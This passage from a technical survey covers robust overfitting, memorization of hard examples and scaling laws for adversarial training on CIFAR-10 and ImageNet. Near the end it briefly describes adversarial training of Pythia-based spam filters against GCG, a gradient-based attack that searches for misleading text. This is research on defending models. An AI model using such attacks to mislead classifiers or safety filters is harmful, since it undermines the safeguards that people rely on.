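The evidence for memorization on CIFAR-10 is quite strong. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set and was 0% when they were not. With only 10,000 training images, ordinary training gave about 78% standard accuracy whether those images were the easiest or the hardest. Adversarial training gave 39.6% robust accuracy with the easiest images but only 8.7% with the hardest, below the 10% expected from guessing.

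Leaving out the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Hard images seem to help with ordinary inputs but make the network less robust. Lee and colleagues explain this with a variant of the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues. In this variant, hard examples have only weak features and a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not on new data.

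Their remedy is to keep the hard images but soften the labels. An easy image of a cat keeps the label "cat" with full certainty, while the label for a hard one gives some probability to the other classes, in proportion to the image's difficulty. The table compares this with other changes to training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adapts its random starting points.

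| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| … without the hardest 10% of images | 86.4% | 52.6% |
| … with all labels softened equally | 87.0% | 52.0% |
| … with labels softened by difficulty | 87.1% | 54.0% |
| … with distillation and weight averaging | 88.3% | 53.5% |
| … with labels softened by difficulty and weight averaging | 87.1% | 55.9% |
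| TRADES | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| TRADES with labels softened by difficulty | 85.4% | 55.2% |

Distillation trains a network on another network's predicted probabilities, and weight averaging uses the average of the weights from several points in training. Together they improved both standard and robust accuracy, so some of the tradeoff comes from the training procedure. But softening labels by difficulty mainly raises robust accuracy, and every method in the table remains at least about seven points below the 95% standard accuracy of ordinary training.

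The measured gain again depends on the attack used for testing. On SVHN, softening labels according to difficulty appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but under Adaptive Auto Attack accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 42.0%.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also argue that adversarial training learns hard examples too thoroughly. They define hard examples as those that still fool the trained network. Many earlier methods were based on the assumption that the network had not learned these examples well enough, and some gave them extra weight. Wang and Liu measured how much an attack changed a network's scores on CIFAR-10 images. Successful attacks changed the scores more than failed attacks did after ordinary training, but less after adversarial training.

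Wang and Liu concluded that the scores near these images are already stable enough, and that the decision boundary is too close. Their method adds a penalty that makes the scores change in proportion to the perturbation, which is meant to help training move the boundary. They report that it improves both standard and robust accuracy on three image datasets. A simpler explanation for their measurement may be that a network gives smaller scores to images it is unsure about, which would leave less room for an attack to change them.

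Models may memorize hard images because they have too little training data. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled images, robust accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 57.8%. This was about half the gain the method gave TRADES without extra images.

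## Robust overfitting in image classifiers

Robust accuracy also depends on how long adversarial training runs. On the usual schedule, robust test error is lowest about halfway through training and then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and showed how common it is. Stopping earlier recovers the lost accuracy, so this part of the loss comes from the training procedure and not from the data distribution.

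### Rising test error

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), using ten steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, just after the learning rate first fell, and had risen to 51.4% by the end of training.

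The group found the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they continued training robust networks that others had published. The table compares the lowest robust test error at any epoch with the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Adversary | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% |
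| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The ℓ∞ radius was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. The ℓ2 radius was about 0.5, except on ImageNet, where the paper gives several different values. The ImageNet results are noisier. In ImageNet training against the ℓ∞ adversary, error on unperturbed images rose from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the network was getting worse in general and not only at resisting attacks.

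On CIFAR-10, by contrast, standard error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust error rose by 8.2 points. A developer who checked only standard test error would not have noticed the robust overfitting.

These results were surprising because, in ordinary deep learning, large networks can fit every training label and still do well on new images. Their test error usually keeps falling or levels off as training continues, so developers tend to train for as long as they can.

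### Early stopping

Rice and colleagues concluded that plain adversarial training with early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains that newer methods had made over it. One of those methods, TRADES, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many people saw as a substantial advance. That figure came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, they got 42.3% from plain PGD training by saving the network at its best epoch.

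Choosing the best epoch using the test images understates robust error, but only slightly here. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, the group used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop. Robust test error was then 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch that was best on the test images.

Early stopping can give lower standard accuracy than full training. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) trained a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.4% at its best epoch to 41.4% at the end, while its standard accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.9%.

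Rice and colleagues also tried common remedies for overfitting with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
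| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(A second table in the paper gives 51.4% as the final error with the ℓ2 penalty.) Penalties strong enough to prevent overfitting made the network worse overall. Only the web images combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone. Early stopping was still needed because test error varied by almost ten points between epochs, even late in training. Gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the curves, but test error still rose and its lowest value was higher.

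### Double descent

As models grow, their test error often falls, rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is often used to explain why very large networks don't overfit. Rice and colleagues varied the width of their networks and found double descent in adversarial training too. Doubling the width of their usual network lowered the best robust error during training from 43.2% to 41.8%, and the robust error at the end of training from 51.4% to 48.8%.

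Robust error rose during training at every network width. A larger network has lower robust error at its best epoch, but the error then rises by nearly as much as in a smaller one. Double descent in model size therefore does not explain robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues concluded that the two are separate phenomena.

Chengyu Dong and colleagues disagreed, because double descent can also occur over the course of training. They kept the learning rate fixed and trained for far longer than usual. In a fairly large network, robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. On this view, robust overfitting is the rising part of a longer curve. The rise still needs explaining, because in ordinary training, double descent over time usually appears only when many training labels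 are wrong, and CIFAR-10 has few such labels.

### Noisy labels and hard examples

Chengyu Dong's group argued that adversarial perturbations themselves create label noise. Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, even if the perturbation has made the image more ambiguous. If the best possible classifier would be only 90% sure that each perturbed image in a group shows a cat, labelling them all "cat" is like having wrong labels on 10% of them.

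They proved a lower bound on this noise that, for small radii, is proportional to ε(1 − q). Here q is the average probability that the best possible classifier assigns to the correct label before any attack. If every original image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound is zero.

To test the idea, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted when the perturbation radius was large, such as 16/255. Training on the original images, or on images with much larger random noise, did not cause overfitting. The effect can therefore occur without an adversary that changes during training, but disturbing the inputs is not enough to cause it.

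Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, also attributed robust overfitting to overconfident labels, but specifically those on hard examples near the decision boundary. They argued that the network learns easy images first and later memorizes the hard ones. They trained two networks from different starting weights and ranked the training images by their loss under attack. The rank correlation between the two networks was 0.85, so the same images tend to be hard for different networks. Lee and colleagues later found further evidence that adversarial training memorizes hard images.

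Neither finding shows that hard images cause the rise in test error. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested this more directly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks with six robust training methods and evaluated each at its best epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which Lee and Chung called "robustly unlearnable", and all 60 correctly classified another 21,899. For a much larger network, only 1,559 images were robustly unlearnable, so the group depends on the network and is not simply a set of mislabeled images.

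They then built training sets from the learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew more severe as that share increased. But it largely disappeared when they trained the network on the predictions of a robust "teacher" network, whose predictions had low confidence on the unlearnable images.

Across five training methods that use a teacher model, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points when the teacher's predictions were confident and 0.5 points when they were uncertain. The peak was also about six points higher with the uncertain teacher.

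Lee and Chung also proved a version of this for a two-layer network that cannot detect one of two useful features. If all the training examples contain the feature it can detect, its robust error on new examples approaches zero. If just a few contain only the other feature, the network memorizes their noise, and its robust error is at least about ½. This failure is easier to produce in the theorem than in practice, because the training adversary can alter only the informative part of an input, while the test adversary can alter all of it.

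### Examples with low loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They noticed that adversarial training with a small ε, which does not overfit, leaves almost all training images with a low loss, while a large ε leaves them spread between low and high losses. To find out which images cause overfitting, they removed some from training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

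Removing low-loss images throughout training prevented robust overfitting, but removing high-loss images starting at epoch 100, just before overfitting normally begins, did not. The images that mattered most were those whose loss became low only after the learning rate dropped. Yu's group suggested that the attack had become too weak on these images for the network to learn anything useful from them.

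Another reading is that removing low-loss images limits how closely the network can fit any image. The network stops training on an image once its loss falls below the threshold, which also prevents memorization. An image whose loss becomes low late in training may well be a hard one that the network has just memorized. The result for high-loss images is harder to reconcile with the memorization account, which predicts that removing the hardest images should help.

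Discarding images also leaves less data, so the group's remedy keeps the low-loss images and makes them harder to fit. One version changes how much these images count in training, and another shifts the network's weights to raise the loss on them. Both versions eliminated robust overfitting and improved robust accuracy.

### Flat minima and weight averaging

Another explanation concerns the weights that training ends up with. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while in a sharp one they raise it steeply. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes training for flatness directly. Let ρ(w) be the average loss on adversarial examples for weights w. The method minimizes

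ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)],

where v is the change to the weights that raises the loss most, with its size in each layer limited to a fixed fraction of that layer's weights. The term in brackets measures sharpness. There are now two adversaries, one changing the images and one changing the weights.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatness drops considerably while a network overfits, so early stopping in effect selects a flatter minimum. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues compared four measures that might predict the robust generalization gap, using networks that included some trained on random labels. Flatness was the most reliable predictor, and the other three often failed.

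This evidence is correlational. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that most methods that reduce robust overfitting reach flatter minima, as does its own method, which softens labels. Sharpness could therefore be a symptom of memorization rather than its cause.

Weight averaging, often combined with distillation, is a simpler remedy. Yinpeng Dong's group compared this combination with several others on CIFAR-10. Their own method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes departures from it. The figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

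| Training method | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| All labels softened equally | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Leaving out images with suspect labels | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% |

The best methods nearly eliminate the decline. But at the best epoch they beat plain training by only about three points, so early stopping would also have preserved most of the accuracy that separates them at the end of training.

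### Overfitting without label noise

Fitting the training data exactly can hurt robustness even without label noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved this for linear regression with more weights than examples in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. In their setting, inputs are Gaussian, the correct output is exactly θ·x, and the adversary may move x by up to ε in any direction that leaves the correct output unchanged.

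The learner fits the data without an adversary and adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of its weights. As λ approaches zero, the learner interpolates, meaning it fits every example exactly. A positive λ has a similar effect to early stopping.

Let a² be the squared error in the learned weights along the direction of θ, and b² the squared error at right angles to it. The standard error is a² + b², and the robust error is

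a² + (1 + ε²)b² + ε√(8b²(a² + b²)/π).

The adversary can exploit only the errors at right angles, so b² counts for more than a². Shrinking the weights increases a² and reduces b². With twice as many weights as examples, θ of length 1 and ε = 0.4, the formulas for large datasets give:

| Penalty λ | a² | b² | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
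| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The exact fit has the lowest standard error, but a mild penalty gives the lowest robust error. The improvement is only about 3%, so the example doesn't show that this mechanism is strong enough to explain the results on images. Donhauser and colleagues also found that early stopping improved both adversarially trained logistic regression and small neural networks that distinguished ones from threes in a cleaned version of MNIST.

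Zhang and Li analysed smooth curve fitting in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (2023). Without a penalty, training against a very small perturbation forces the curve to be flat at every training input, much like the robust fit to the staircase. They showed that this can give a higher error on new inputs than ordinary fitting, but that the right penalty can make it lower.

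These proofs concern the exact fit that each learner chooses. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier results leave open whether some other exact fit would be robust. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that such fits exist when the classes are well separated and the radius is small enough. Under these conditions, infinitely many networks have almost no adversarial training error and still generalize robustly. If the function to be learned is smooth enough, these networks need only about as many parameters as there are examples. The proof constructs the networks directly rather than by training them, so adversarial training may never produce them.

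### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed that overfitted networks stop using features that several classes share. For example, wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs, but because trucks also have wheels, they raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. The training label gives "car" a probability of 1, so any probability the network gives to "truck" adds to the loss. Early in training, shared features still reduce the loss overall, but later the network can reduce it further only by relying on features specific to cars.

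To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to each class's score on attacked test images. The more similar two classes' contributions are, the more the classes share features. On CIFAR-10, this similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and was much lower by epoch 200. It changed less when ε was small, and changed little when the network trained on another network's softer predictions.

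The account explains why softer labels help, since they give "truck" some probability when the image shows a car. But softer labels also discourage memorization, so their benefit fits both explanations. Wei and colleagues themselves think the network memorizes training images at the same stage.

### Changing the adversary's goal

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack raises the same loss that the network is trained to lower, as in a zero-sum game. But a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) gives the attack and the network different objectives. For each wrong class, the attack looks for the perturbation that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the most successful of these perturbations. The network is trained to lower the usual loss on the resulting image.

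The paper reports that this removes robust overfitting. In its learning curves, PGD training overfits after the first learning-rate drop and the new method does not. The curves measure robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, which is weaker evidence than AutoAttack would give. They also don't show why the change works, because changing the training attack affects both which images have a low loss and how closely the network can fit them.

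Robust overfitting may also arise from the training steps themselves. A small change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump, and the gradient jumps with it. Yinpeng Dong's group proved that the gradient can change by up to 2εK more than in ordinary training, where K measures how quickly the ordinary gradient varies with the input. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory in which such jumps add a term to the bound on test error and so contribute to robust overfitting.

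### Tests between the explanations

Two common kinds of evidence do little to show which of these explanations is right. Robust overfitting disappears when ε is small, but this fits all of them, because the causes they propose (noisy labels, jumps in the gradient and the pressure to drop shared features) disappear too. Remedies based on different theories also give nearly the same final accuracy, so the success of one remedy doesn't settle which theory is correct.

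*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined temporal ensembling, which came from the memorization account, with the weight perturbation that Yu and colleagues used on low-loss images. The two remedies had competing justifications. If they corrected different faults, using both should have helped more than using one, but the combination had no higher robust accuracy than weight perturbation alone and behaved almost identically. After 200 epochs with weight perturbation, the network assigned the correct class of a training image an average probability of only about 0.4. Both remedies may therefore work by keeping the network from becoming too confident on its training images.

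It is still unclear whether hard-to-learn images cause robust overfitting. Yu's group removed the images with the highest loss in a single training run and the network still overfitted, but Lee and Chung made overfitting worse by adding images that all 60 networks got wrong. Running both selection methods on the same network would show whether the difference between them matters.

It is also unclear whether sharp minima or the loss of shared features causes overfitting or merely accompanies it. Testing this would require changing one of them without changing how closely the network fits its training images. Even a complete explanation of the late rise in robust error would leave most of the robust error on CIFAR-10 unexplained, since the best epoch in Rice and colleagues' main experiment still had a robust error of 43.2%.

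## The price of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

In 2020, robust error on CIFAR-10 was above 40% even with early stopping. Researchers have since reduced it to about 25% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, mainly by training on images made by generative models. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million such images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) achieved lower robust error with 50 million from a newer generator. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) shows how to divide computation between a larger network and more images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer.

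| Year | Work | Images added to the 50,000 real ones | Training computation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | none | – | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 from the web | – | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | none | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 2 × 10²⁰ | 88.74% | 66.10% |
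| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 50 million generated | 2 × 10²¹ | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The accuracies come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, except those in the last row, which come from the paper. The computation figures, in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), are rough estimates based on each network's size or speed and the number of images it processed.

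The 2024 network was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026. MeanSparse had seemed to raise that network's robust accuracy to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced the figure to 73.10%, lower than the network's score without MeanSparse. The 74.97% from Wu's group appears to be the highest published score that has not been refuted. It is not on the leaderboard, but AutoAttack is usually reliable for networks that rely only on adversarial training.

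Almost all the progress since 2020 depends on added images. The best RobustBench entry trained only on the 50,000 real images has a robust accuracy of 58.1%, one percentage point higher than the best in 2020.

### Training on generated images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Gowal's generator made images without labels, so a classifier had to supply pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training. Wang's group used a generator that makes images of a requested class, such as "frog", so each image comes with a label.

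Wang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images to see how many are useful. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 88.2% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
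| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappeared with 500,000 or more generated images. Adding more images beyond that helped little, partly because each run processed only 20 million images in total, too few to make full use of a larger collection. With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, longer training made the network worse.

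The classifier hardly needs the real images once the generator has trained on them. A network that Bartoldson's group trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% standard accuracy, slightly better than Wang's best network.

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 adds no information beyond the dataset's 50,000 labelled images, so any lower bound on the number of examples applies to the generator and classifier as a single learner. Between 2020 and 2023, the best robust accuracy for one network architecture rose from 57.1% to 70.7% with no new real images. At least 13 points of the robust error in 2020 therefore came from the training method rather than too little information in the data.

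New real images can still help a lot. On TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% by adding a million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.3%.

The quality of the generated images matters, but researchers disagree about how much. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. In Wang's experiments with a million images, robust accuracy rose from 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 to 62.8% at 2.5 and 63.4% at 1.8. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that quality is the main reason generated images help. They cite evidence that these images are easier to classify than real ones.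 Wang's group, by contrast, had found that training accuracy fell as they added generated images, and suggested that some of these images are hard to classify robustly. But training accuracy would also fall if the network had too many images to memorize.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that describes how error falls as networks and datasets grow. Bartoldson and colleagues did 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using more than 10²² FLOPs. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images from seven sources, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so the results show the value of each additional image.

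Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. The fitted law for the test loss under a 40-step PGD attack is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + F)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + F)^0.16.

The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. The third is a floor that remains however large the network and the number of images become. Poor images raise this floor. They also shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less. The group fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best generator and the two FID exponents to runs with three other generators. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

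Here L is the TRADES loss, which covers both standard and robust errors. A second fit gives robust accuracy as roughly 1.26 − 0.75L. The table applies both formulas to the two record networks and to three hypothetical cases.

| Case | Loss from network size | Loss from amount of data | Floor | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's best network | 0.064 | 0.107 | 0.567 | 70.5% |
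| Bartoldson's best network | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.563 | 73.6% |
| Unlimited size and data, same image quality | 0 | 0 | 0.563 | 84% |
| 10³⁰ FLOPs, perfect images | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.480 | 89% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect images | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

The predictions for the two real networks are within 0.2 points of the measured 70.69% and 73.71%. About 80% of the best network's loss is the floor, which only better images could lower.

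Training at this scale takes a lot of computation because each image needs a ten-step attack. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the attack takes 20 passes. Computing the TRADES loss and updating the weights bring the total to the equivalent of 27 forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. For these networks, a whole run takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs.

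As computation increases, the network size and number of images that minimize the loss grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, both should be roughly ten times larger. By this rule, Wang's network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than that of Wang's network.

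The group estimated that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs then available. That estimate assumes perfect training images. By the formula, the network would have nearly 3 trillion parameters and be trained on about 45 trillion images of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

This is an extrapolation to 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 700 million times the computation of the group's largest run. The predicted ceiling also depends on the form of the equation. A second form, which treats image quality differently, gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48 and a ceiling of about 87%. The conclusion that scale alone is impractical is safer than the exact ceiling, because it would hold even if the computation needed were thousands of times smaller.

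### Attacks that mislead people

A ceiling of 90% would make sense if some attacks changed what an image shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified, including those it got wrong only under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group classified both the original and attacked versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, classified only the attacked versions.

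The people were right about 64% of the attacked images on average, 25% less often than for the originals. If they had also been right about the other 7,371 test images, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.5%. GPT-4 would have scored 85.3% by the same calculation.

The group called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test. For 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse looked like a dog. The other invalid images no longer clearly showed anything. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%.

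For some images, the usual radius of 8/255 is large enough to change the true label, although it was meant never to do so. A classifier that sees as people do will fail on these images, so it cannot score 100%. A perfect score may still be possible in principle, because Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than twice this radius apart. A classifier could therefore keep the label "horse" on every altered version of a horse, and the benchmark would count this as correct even for a version that people call a dog.

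The human figure of 90.5% closely matches the scaling law's ceiling, but this is weak support for the law. The attacks targeted a network, and people would probably do worse against attacks designed for human vision. The participants also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals, so about three of the 9.5 points they lost were not due to the attack. The study had only three participants, all colleagues.

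Attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. In one example, ten steps of PGD made a horse look like something between a horse and a dog. Training on such images with their original labels could add the kind of label noise that Chengyu Dong's group blamed for robust overfitting.

### The remaining loss of standard accuracy

As robust accuracy rose, the loss of standard accuracy shrank. According to *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2020 had an average standard accuracy of 84.6%, and those from 2024 averaged 91.4%. The ordinary network on RobustBench has a standard accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. Bartoldson's best network is only 1.1 points less accurate than that network on unaltered images, and Wu's is a point more accurate.

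That comparison favours the robust networks, which are larger and trained on millions of extra images. The best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* has a standard accuracy of 99.5%, 5.8 points above Bartoldson's network and 3.7 above Wu's. Where *VanillaBench* could match a robust network to an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the gap averages 7.6 points. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robust training on accuracy, which would require training one network both ways on the same generated images.

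The tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy has also changed. In the original TRADES experiments, raising the weight on robustness from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy slightly more than it lowered standard accuracy. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 1.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 1.0 points, and that going above 5 gave no further gain. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 5 for a transformer, standard accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4% and robust accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0%.

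These results fit the account by Raghunathan and colleagues, in which much of the lost accuracy comes from limited data and better training can recover it. They do not rule out a smaller conflict between standard and robust accuracy, of the kind Tsipras and colleagues constructed. MixedNUTS, an ensemble that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.2% standard and 69.7% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its standard accuracy is two points higher than that of Wang's best network, and its robust accuracy is one point lower.

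Robust networks lose more standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes but only 500 real training images for each. The best RobustBench entry has 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* reports that robust networks average 17.5 points lower in standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, or 14.0 points lower when only exact matches are counted.

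### What another point costs

According to the law that Bartoldson's group fitted, raising robust accuracy from 73.7% to 74.7% with images of the same quality would take about two and a half times the computation. Each further point would multiply the computation by a larger factor, and reaching 80% would take several thousand times the computation.

The transformers of Wu and colleagues follow a similar pattern. All of them trained on the 50 million images that Wang's group had generated.

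| Network | Epochs | Relative training time | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last run gained 3.7 points with 16 times the training time, so each point required roughly doubling the training time. At the reported speed, the run would have taken about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

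The law does not exactly fit these networks. For a convolutional network of about the same size that processes as many images, it predicts a robust accuracy of about 73%, two points below Wu's result. The law also assumes that each image is new, whereas Wu's network trained on each generated image about eight times on average, evidently with little harm.

Changing the training method can take much less computation than scaling up. Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model both to make images and to guide adversarial training, where they push the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the clean version of the same image. For the smaller transformer with 2,000 epochs, this raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and standard accuracy to 95.13%. On CIFAR-10, it adds only about 4% to the training time. Tripling the number of epochs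 had raised robust accuracy more, to 72.52%, but standard accuracy less.

With only the real CIFAR-10 images as data, the method also raised standard accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%.

### ImageNet and text

Generated images also help on ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a pretrained convolutional network, reaching 71.9% standard and 49.4% robust accuracy. Adding 4 million generated images raised these to 74.4% and 54.3%, and also matching the diffusion model's features raised them to 76.3% and 56.4%.

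No one appears to have fitted a comparable scaling law for worst-case attacks on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points each time the number of parameters grows tenfold. But that figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and standard sets of distorted images, none of which is designed to find a particular network's worst case. A network could do well on all of these and still have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

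Results for text classifiers are more encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied spam filters built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes pretrained on the same amount of text. It measured how much computation each filter needed for adversarial training before GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for misleading text, succeeded less than 10% of the time. This computation grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation for adversarial training but ten times as much for pretraining, so adversarial training took up a smaller share of the total.

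This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 law, because the text study holds the target fixed and makes the model larger, while the law describes what it takes to raise the target. The training attack also mattered for text. No model of any size reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

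## Reward models trained to resist optimization

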